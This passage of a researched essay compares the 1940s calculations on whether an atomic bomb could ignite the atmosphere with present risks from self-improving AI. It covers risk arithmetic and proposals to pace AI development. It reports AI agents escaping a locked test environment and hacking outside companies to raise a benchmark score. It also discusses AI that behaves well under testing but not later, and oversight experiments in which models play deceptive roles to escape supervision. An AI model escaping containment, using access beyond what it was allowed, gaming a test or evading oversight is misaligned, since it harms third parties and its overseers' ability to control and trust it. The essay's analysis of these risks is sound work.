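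A margin of 1.6 sounds frighteningly small. However, it applies only at a temperature far beyond anything that a bomb could produce in the air:

| | Temperature in degrees |
|---|---|
| Air around an early atomic bomb | About 1 million |
| Centre of the sun (1946 estimate) | 20 million |
| Deuterium starts to burn (wartime estimate) | 400 million |
| Losses are 60 times gains | 35 billion |
| Losses are 1.6 times gains | About 116 billion |

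Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also deliberately exaggerated the danger when they calculated the 1.6. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that got past their repulsion would fuse, and that each fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV. They counted all of that energy as heat for the surrounding nuclei. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value. A realistic estimate would have given a much larger margin.

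### The size of the fire

Heating a speck of air to 10 MeV would not be enough to ignite the atmosphere, because the helium nuclei from the first reactions would leave the hot region before hitting other nuclei and carry their energy into cold air. The report gives the distance they travel as about 57 metres, so a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with at least that radius.

A ball of that size contains about 4 × 10^31 nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the nuclei have an average energy of 15 MeV each, so heating them would take 6 × 10^32 MeV, or about 23,000 megatons of TNT. That is more than a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion, without counting what the electrons would absorb. The report also estimated that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy could go into heating the air this way, so Trinity fell short by a factor of about 100 million. The largest bomb ever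 exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 1/460 of the energy needed to heat such a ball.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to ignite the atmosphere, while the plutonium in the Trinity bomb would have fitted in a coffee mug.

They also considered a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei become carbon and oxygen. These heavier fragments would stop sooner, so a ball of air about 7 metres in radius would be large enough. But the reaction releases less energy, so the losses would exceed the gains by a wider margin.

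A fireball can't stay at its starting temperature, because its enormous pressure pushes it outwards and mixes its heat into the surrounding air. When its radius doubles, the same energy has to heat eight times as much air, so the energy per nucleus falls to an eighth. A reaction that needs extreme heat has to finish before the fireball cools.

If the hot region were large enough, X-rays could no longer leave it freely, but the energy losses would increase because the X-rays would bounce off fast electrons in the hot air and, on average, take energy from them. This effect is a form of Compton scattering, named after the same Arthur Compton who met Oppenheimer at the lake. The report's summary concludes that, because of this effect, even a bomb of the necessary size could not start a chain reaction in air.

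The report is less confident on its last page, which leaves open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one analysed. It adds that even if a reaction stopped after a few hundred metres, the shock and radioactive contamination might be catastrophic worldwide. The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks good experimental data.

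### What the physicists knew before the test

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Some people have inferred that nobody checked until after the test, while others misdate the report to before it. The confusion goes back to at least 2001, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a mailing list for a reliable source in a message titled *Igniting the atmosphere ref*. He had found five conflicting claims, including that Bethe had proved ignition impossible before the test and that Konopinski had proved it only afterwards.

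Both claims are partly true. Bethe did his calculation in 1942. Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, which opened in 1943. Bethe told Horgan that Konopinski's more detailed work had settled the matter before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but historians know it only from references in other documents. The surviving version is the 1946 paper, which may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly.

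The official history by Hawkins and colleagues supports Bethe. It records that the project gave "the most careful attention" to the danger early on. They wrote it in 1946 and 1947, so it too is a later account.

The best evidence that physicists studied the risk before Trinity is a letter Teller sent to Fermi in October 1945, three months after the test and ten months before LA-602. Teller assured Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". The physicists had therefore already reached conclusions when they tested the bomb. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and was presenting it as the safer case, so he had a reason to exaggerate the earlier uncertainty. But his letter is still hard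 to reconcile with the claim that nobody had studied the risk before the test.

The conclusions also relied on theory. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, and they think the physicists therefore could not strictly rule out ignition. But a measurement would probably have shown a lower reaction rate than the physicists assumed, because they had already made each nucleus about as large a target as theory allowed.

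Bethe (1946) defended this kind of reasoning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946. The American navy was about to test atomic bombs in the Pacific, including one under water, and several scientists had written to him because they feared the sea might explode. Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize in physics, was among those worried. He thought even the best mind lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen so far beyond existing experience.

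Bethe replied that the nuclei in heated air or water would move more slowly than those physicists already studied in the laboratory, so the physics was familiar. He wrote that new phenomena were likely at higher energies, but that the theory had worked well whenever experimenters tested it at lower ones. The greatest danger was a resonance, a particular energy at which nuclei react far more often than usual. Bethe had allowed for the strongest possible resonance and still found the reaction far too weak.

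Bethe also used the stars as a check. They contain the same common elements as air and water, at much higher temperatures, yet take millions or billions of years to burn. A star can keep its reactions going only because it is so large that its heat escapes slowly. A small hot region in the sea would lose its heat to the surrounding water almost at once. Bethe admitted that this evidence was weaker than it looked, because astronomers had to calculate the temperatures inside stars from theory. He also insisted that physicists repeat the analysis before testing any improved bomb.

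In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who worked on it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the government wanted to know. Wiescher and Langanke report that the nuclei fused less often than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the assumption had overestimated the danger.

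The question came back in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, warned in the *Bulletin* that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the sea. The government asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to check. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the laboratory's director, describes a computer calculation of a 375-megaton explosion in air whose nitrogen was several times as reactive as the nuclei's size would suggest. The reactions stopped in a tiny fraction of a second, after adding less than 2.5 percent to the energy of the explosion. The laboratory also modelled a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium and a sea of pure heavy water, and neither burned.

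Batzel gave another argument that doesn't depend on reaction rates. Even if all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, almost all the energy would become radiation, and the temperature would settle below about 17 million degrees, far too cool to ignite the air next to it. He concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was "completely impossible".

In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the energy of Tsar Bomba.

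(The dates of the secret documents are muddled too. Wiescher and Langanke say that the government declassified LA-602 in 1979. But Batzel's letter, written in December 1975, already lists it as declassified in February 1973.)

### The "three in a million" figure

The best-known number in the story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the interview, in which Compton told Buck he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on.

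This would have been an extraordinary decision, because the world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, and a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting everyone who would otherwise have been born later. If Compton had used such a threshold, the popular version would be right that the project knowingly accepted a small risk to everyone on Earth.

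There is little reason to believe that Compton set a numerical limit. He had described the same conversation with Oppenheimer three years earlier in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, and the passage that RealClearHistory's *Truman Unleashes Dawn of Atomic Age* (2017) quotes from it gives no number. Compton wrote that if there was a real possibility that a bomb could ignite the sea or the air, "these bombs must never be made", and that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

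Nautilus notes that many of Compton's supposed answers to Buck repeat his memoir almost word for word, and asks how much of the interview took place. Buck may have talked to Compton and then used the memoir to fill out her notes. In that case, he could really have given her the number, perhaps as an illustration, or she could have misunderstood him. Bethe thought Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton.

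The number also doesn't fit the physics in LA-602, which contains no probability of ignition. The report's safety factor compares two rates of energy flow, so a value of 1.6 doesn't translate into a percentage chance of disaster. To get a probability from it, the physicists would have had to estimate how likely each of their assumptions was to be wrong, and by how much, and nothing in the surviving report suggests that they did. It would also have been a strange coincidence for the result to fall just below Compton's limit.

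When Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied in the *Bulletin* that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He later described it less absolutely, saying his own first calculation had shown it to be "incredibly unlikely". The two statements are compatible if the first describes what he knew in 1976 and the second what he found in 1942, so the first is not evidence that he was certain from the beginning.

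Bethe's account of Compton is not fully reliable either. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still worried when Compton gave the interview, but he dated the interview to about 1947 or 1948, which was wrong by more than a decade. If Compton had not seen the calculations, however, he was in a poor position to quote their result.

The figure has changed as people have repeated it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's figure. Neither version should be used as the Manhattan Project's estimate of the risk.

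### Fermi's bets

On the eve of the Trinity test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In some versions, he also offered odds on whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. People often cite this story as proof that he thought the danger was real.

Bethe, who knew Fermi well, said that Fermi did not believe the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and was joking to relieve the tension. The bet itself supports this account. If the world ended, nobody could collect or pay, so the odds people accept in such a bet don't show what they think will happen.

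The scientists did place serious bets on how powerful the explosion would be. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* lists some of their guesses, in thousands of tons of TNT. Teller chose 45, Bethe 8 and Oppenheimer 0.3, while Norman Ramsey bet on a complete failure. Rabi won with 18. In July 1945 the physicists agreed that the air would not burn, but their guesses for the size of a successful explosion differed by a factor of 150. The yield was hard to predict because it depended on how well a complicated device would work, whereas ignition would have been impossible at any of the yields they guessed.

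The joke left some people uneasy. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior officials, had expected a quick flash. When the white light seemed to fill the sky for several seconds, his first thought was that the reaction they had joked about a few minutes earlier had happened. Bethe said the idea never occurred to him during the test. He was worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

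Today I Found Out adds that soldiers guarding the site took Fermi's offer seriously and some asked to leave, which infuriated Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge of the test. The article gives no first-hand source for this. If it happened, it shows that the soldiers had not heard about the secret calculations, rather than that the calculations were in doubt.

Germany's bomb project lost its priority for practical reasons, though some people have concluded from Albert Speer's recollections that Hitler gave up the bomb to protect the planet. Speer recalled asking Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without end and getting no definite answer. He also recalled that Hitler disliked the thought of ruling a "glowing star".

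### Castle Bravo

The same laboratory later made a serious mistake about a nuclear reaction. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15.

The fuel was a solid compound of deuterium and lithium. Natural lithium comes in two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 would absorb neutrons and produce tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium. They expected the lithium-7, which made up more than half of the bomb's lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. The explosion therefore produced much more tritium than they had planned for. The extra fusion produced more fast neutrons, which split more of the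 uranium around the fuel.

The wind carried radioactive debris over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Several hundred people were exposed, and one of the boat's 23 crew died later that year. In a reply to Yudkowsky's message, John Clark (2001) recalled a book by Bernard O'Keefe, who attended many American tests. Clark wrote that observers 50 miles from Bravo forgot their scientific training for a few seconds, although they had seen many explosions.

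Bravo shows that capable physicists with years of experience and a strong reason to be right can leave out a reaction that matters. The calculation about the atmosphere was less vulnerable to such a mistake because it had a different purpose. Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, so they used their best guess for each reaction and left out those that seemed unimportant. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they assumed that nitrogen would react as readily as theory allowed. A similar assumption about lithium-7 would have led Bravo's designers to predict a much larger explosion.

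An upper limit can be wrong if it leaves out an entire process, so the reservation at the end of LA-602 was sensible. In 1974 the physicist J. R. McNally suggested a different chain of reactions, which he considered the most dangerous in air. Batzel answered with laboratory measurements showing that the reactions were more than ten times too weak to keep the chain going, even at temperatures no bomb could reach.

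An error the size of Bravo's would have mattered in one part of the ignition calculation. If fusion had produced two and a half times as much energy as the report assumed, the safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen to 0.64, and air at 116 billion degrees would have heated itself. But at 35 billion degrees, energy losses would still have been 24 times the gains, and the Trinity bomb would still have had only about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to heat enough air to the dangerous temperature.

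## Where the ignition comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Zhao uses the comparison with the Manhattan Project to argue that a few people may risk everyone's lives and that competition makes them accept the risk. Others use the same story to argue that AI developers should calculate the danger before they go ahead, as the physicists did. The history supports some of these three claims much better than others.

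A published reply to Zhao argues that the physicists had ruled out ignition before the test, so the test was not a gamble that AI developers could repeat. The reply is right about the test, but it goes a little too far in putting the probability of ignition at zero, because the physicists' conclusion rested on theory rather than measurement. Zhao's claim about AI could still be right even if Zhao is wrong about 1945.

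### A few people deciding for everyone

In the summer of 1942, Compton and a few theorists had to decide what to do about Teller's question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Almost no one whose life depended on the answer had heard of the bomb. If Bethe had found a real danger, the same few people would have chosen whether to continue, and no legislature or newspaper could have objected. The comparison holds to the extent that a small group was able to risk everyone's lives in secret. But the physicists did not knowingly do so, because they had concluded that the air could not burn.

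AI developers have no such conclusion to rely on. Conitzer quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Patryk Grzelak, who also worked at Anthropic, commented in akrolsmir's copy of the July statement: "Developing technology shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival." If they are right, AI is a clearer case of a few people gambling with everyone's lives than the first bomb was.

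AI development is less secret than the Manhattan Project was. Employees publish their fears, and anyone can dispute them. Outsiders still can't examine a model that a company keeps to itself, but they know about the possible danger. The public in 1945 didn't know that physicists had considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

### Whether rivalry made the physicists reckless

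The ignition story gives almost no support to the claim that competition makes people accept catastrophic risks. Oppenheimer took Teller's question to Compton when American officials believed that Germany was well ahead. At that point, fear of a rival was most likely to make the physicists accept a chance of ending the world, but Bethe checked the calculation instead.

The physicists never had to choose between safety and winning, because the calculation indicated that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody knows what they would have done if Bethe had found a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Compton's memoir suggests that he would have stopped the project, but he wrote it long after the question had been settled, and Groves or Roosevelt might have overruled him.

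Better evidence for Zhao's fear comes from people who work at AI companies, in comments that akrolsmir copied. Jon Wolverton of Google wrote that competition seems to constrain every AI lab to minimise its work on catastrophic risks. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and will eventually meet problems that need more time. People who sign a statement about slowing down are not a representative sample of AI researchers, but they write from experience of their own workplaces.

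### A question the physicists could answer

Teller's question was precise, and where the physicists were unsure of a number they could assume the worst. RSI differs on almost every point:

| | Ignition of the air | RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does heated air gain energy faster than it loses it? | No agreed version |
| Theory | Well-tested nuclear physics, extended to new conditions | No agreed theory of what a self-improving AI would become |
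| Worst case | Every close collision causes fusion | Nobody knows how to set an upper limit |
| Moment of decision | One test, on a known date | Companies hand over research by degrees |
| Response to testing | Nitrogen reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it | An AI might behave well in tests and badly later |

In another of the comments, Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, described the problem in the table's last row. Researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, he wrote, but they can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

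A working group that Conitzer joined in October 2026 shows how far people are from agreeing on when to proceed with RSI. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, had asked the group for specific, achievable conditions under which proceeding would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were fairly concrete, such as repairing weaknesses in cybersecurity. Others were as ambitious as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was that the AI should not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

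Conitzer suspects that the conditions varied so widely because people were imagining different outcomes. RSI might fizzle out and produce only a somewhat better AI. If it took off, Conitzer distinguishes three levels of what might follow:

1. **A supercharged version of today's AI.** It hacks computers and proves theorems far more easily, but hardly acts outside the digital world except through connections that already exist.
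2. **AI that acts in the physical world by itself.** It might run robot factories and build new ones, but people can still follow its reasoning.
3. **AI that thinks in concepts people can't grasp.** They see the world changing without understanding what is happening. Even if the AI wanted their opinion, asking for it would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

Each level calls for different preparation. Better cybersecurity would help a great deal at the first level and perhaps very little at the third. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show that the second level is likely but the third is not. He notes that Anthropic seems to expect something milder, since it has written that drug trials, elections and other slow processes would still set the pace of most people's lives.

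When Teller raised the question of ignition, the theorists at Berkeley knew at once what they had to calculate. A group of sceptics who met in 2026 to find the equivalent calculation for AI had no such ready answer, though one group at one event can't show what the whole field thinks.

Some researchers hope that AI will fill the gap by doing the research on alignment, the work of making AI pursue what people want. Conitzer welcomes the help but thinks that fully automating this research is a contradiction in terms, because people would first have to align the AI that took it over, and they would have to get that last piece of alignment work right by themselves.

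### How far to trust a reassuring calculation

Even if someone did produce a calculation showing that RSI was safe, it could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, P(X | A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(X | A).

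Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 0.1 percent chance that its argument contains a serious error, and if it does, the risk is 1 percent. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The first term adds almost nothing, so the total risk is about 10,000 times what the report says. (Ord and colleagues use a 0.1 percent risk in the case of error, which gives a total of about one in a million.)

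A 0.1 percent chance of error is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. A calculation with correct arithmetic can still be wrong if its model or the underlying theory is incomplete. Castle Bravo's designers understood nuclear reactions but left one out of their model. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was far too low because the theory of his time did not include radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about.

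Physicists have faced this problem again since 1945. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the planet. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been alive to observe it. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula needs a separate number for the risk when the argument is flawed.

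Estimates of very small probabilities deserve the least trust. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper points out that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

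Bethe's claim that ignition is "simply impossible" therefore also depends on the physics being right. The conclusion is so strong because several arguments support it: the energy balance of hot air, the limited heat of a bomb and the slow burning of the stars. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The arguments about the air share some physics, so they aren't fully independent, and Bethe published the comparison with stars only after the test. But an error in one would not necessarily invalidate the others.

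One objection to this reasoning is that it could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause one. RSI is different because people can describe how it might go wrong.

The formula matters most for a company that says its AI is almost perfectly safe. Suppose it puts the risk of catastrophe from its next model at one in a million. If there is a 10 percent chance that its argument is flawed, and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the company's figure. A hidden error would hardly change the estimate of a developer who already puts the risk at 10 percent. That developer's problem is the lack of a good argument that the risk is low.

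### Acceptable risk

The risks that AI developers state are enormous by the standards of other dangerous technologies:

| Risk | Figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in American aircraft accidents | Below 1 in 100,000 per hour | Official limit |
| Damage to an American reactor's core | Below 1 in 10,000 per year | Official limit |
| Vaporising the Earth with an atomic bomb | About 3 in a million | Limit that Buck attributed to Compton |
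| Catastrophic outcome from AI | 10 to 25 percent | Amodei's estimate |
| AI killing all humans within a decade | Over 10 percent | Evan Hubinger's estimate |

The aircraft and reactor figures come from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), and Amodei's from *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, gave his estimate in September 2026, according to *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026). He considers the current risk low, and his warning is about a future without proper safeguards, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

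A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. The comparison is not quite fair, because Compton was considering a bomb, while the AI estimates cover everything that all developers might do over many years. But if a total risk of 10 percent came from 100 equally dangerous training runs, each would carry a risk of about 0.1 percent, still some 350 times Compton's supposed limit.

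The AI figures are also much less reliable than official safety limits. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent but told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Yet uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ignore the warnings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that even a small chance of a huge disaster deserves attention. It points out that the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded had no large statistical trials either.

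Tegmark, Engels and colleagues propose that AI developers calculate, rather than guess, a "Compton constant", the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. Their method has weaker language models try to supervise stronger ones in four simple games and extrapolates from the results. It assumes that models told to play a deceptive role behave like AI that is actually trying to escape, and that each stage of supervision is independent of the others. When the stronger model was far more capable than its supervisor, supervision succeeded 9.4 percent of the time in a simulated escape and 51.7 percent in a debate, where a judge could get 50 percent by guessing. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90 percent probability that highly advanced AI would threaten human existence.

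(The name rests on a shaky story, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge by calling it apocryphal. They also print Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times what Buck reported.)

These games can't provide a trustworthy estimate of the risk from RSI, but the work highlights another difference from Trinity. If each generation of AI brings a new chance of losing control, small risks accumulate. At a 1 percent risk per generation, the chance of having kept control falls to half after 69 generations, or about 17 years if a company produces four a year. At 10 percent, it takes fewer than seven generations, or about 20 months. One good calculation before the first test would not be enough unless it also applied to every later system.

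People have not agreed on who should decide how much of this risk to accept. Public agencies set the limits for aircraft and reactors, and people can choose not to fly. In 1942 the people building the bomb made the decision. In AI it is mainly company executives who decide, although Jason Wolfe of OpenAI notes in the July comments that his company has said democratic processes should determine the pace of progress. Wolfe adds that the public can't make that decision without better information about what the companies are training and using internally. Even a democratic decision in the United States would leave out most of the people at risk, who live in other countries.

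Executives can reply that stopping would not remove the danger if a less careful rival carried on. This is a reason to judge a company by how much it changes the total risk, which it might raise only slightly or even lower. But the company has a stake in the answer, so it should not be the only judge.

Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess a risk as objectively as it can, that a separate team argue that the danger is real, and that each criticise the other. Such teams would make it harder for a developer to reach the answer it wanted, though they could not tell society what risk to accept.

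### A runaway chain reaction

In the July comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is racing towards a point at which AI's ability to create better AI becomes critical, "just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Like Teller's question, this comparison is about whether a process can keep itself going. But unlike the ignition Teller asked about, a chain reaction does occur in an atomic bomb, and physicists can also run one safely in a reactor.

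The multiplication factor of a reactor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows above 1. How quickly it grows also depends on the time between generations. In a typical reactor, most neutrons cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If they all did, a factor of 1.001 would multiply the power about 20,000-fold in one second. But a little under 1 percent of the neutrons emerge seconds later. As long as the reaction can't keep going without these, an average generation takes about a tenth of a second, and the same factor increases the power by only about 1 percent a second, which gives operators time to push in the control rods.

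Burtsev's reproduction number is the equivalent for RSI, as it measures whether each advance in AI leads to a larger one. The time people spend on training, testing and review corresponds to the lag of delayed neutrons. If a company automates the reviews and shortens its training runs, progress can speed up dramatically even if the improvement from one generation to the next is no larger than before.

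The comparison is weaker on measurement. Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 by adding layers of uranium and graphite. They counted neutrons as it grew and predicted which layer would bring the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, to 1. When they started the reactor, the factor was about 1.0006 and the power doubled roughly every two minutes. AI companies have no equivalent of the neutron count. A better AI could also change how its successors are built, and so change the factor itself, whereas the fuel in a reactor has no effect on the reactor's design.

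A factor of 1 or less also guarantees much less in AI than in a reactor, because a company could prevent an intelligence explosion and still lose control of its AI. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an example in which a company moves more and more of its AI workforce from improving AI to overseeing it. By the time AI is 100 times as capable as at the start, 90 percent of the workforce is on oversight, which is just enough to turn an explosion into steady exponential growth. But the example assumes that oversight research quickly gets harder, so oversight has improved only about 13-fold by then. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether oversight has to grow as fast as capability to be adequate.

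## Slowing down together or alone

If developers can't make oversight improve faster, they can slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, which people in the field call pacing. A company or country that is ahead can do this alone, but its lead will shrink. Companies in one country can agree to slow down together, and so can the United States and China.

| Who slows down | What others must be able to see | What discourages cheating | Cost if rivals don't slow down |
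|---|---|---|---|
| One company or country | Nothing, though it has to know how far ahead it is | Nothing, because it has made no agreement | It uses up its lead |
| All companies in one country | What each company trains, and which models its researchers use | Laws, inspectors and penalties | A company that refuses to join wins customers, and the country loses ground abroad |
| The United States and China | Where the chips are and what they are doing | The threat that the other side will start again | The country that held back falls behind, perhaps permanently if premise 3 is right |

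In 2026 individual companies slowed down briefly, while plans for doing it together remained proposals.

### What AI employees asked for in July

Pacing the Frontier, the statement on which Zhao commented, came out on 28 July 2026. The signatories' only request was for the American government to back international work on the technical and political tools people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

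akrolsmir's copy from that day lists 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), in which the congressman endorsed the statement.

Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked for tools to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who wanted to stop at once could therefore sign alongside someone who wanted only the ability to stop in an emergency. Even a government determined to race could use a reliable way to see how advanced its rival is.

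A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios. He later said developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself.

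### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

The Hugging Face attack was also one of two reasons Amodei gave in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the agents had acted like a fanatical group, with some sacrificing themselves so that others could succeed. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

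Amodei saw little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models can do both, and he now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

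The evaluators matter most for an agreement among companies, because someone working in the building can tell which model a company's researchers used last week and an outsider can't. But under a voluntary arrangement, an evaluator who sees a violation has to rely on the company to stop it.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring such arrangements. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block models that reached certain capability levels without corresponding improvements in safety.

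His most specific proposal was a speed limit to prevent full RSI. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

The wait would have the most effect if AI did all the research. Suppose each generation were twice as capable as the last and took no time to build. A company could then produce 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, increasing capability 67-million-fold, or four with a 90-day wait, increasing it 16-fold. Real models take time to train, so the difference would be smaller. The wait would give people time to react, as delayed neutrons do for the operators of a nuclear reactor.

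A company could try to get around the rule by giving its researchers a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the one before. Regulators would have to count the small improvements together.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier,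 Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its first public sale of shares, so it now has many more investors to answer to if restraint loses it customers.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and the AI Futures Project calculated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Both can be right, because a delay in training can cost a company sales while Anthropic's researchers keep working and can use what they learn in the later model.

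In the same model, the waiting period delays progress more. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months. These figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

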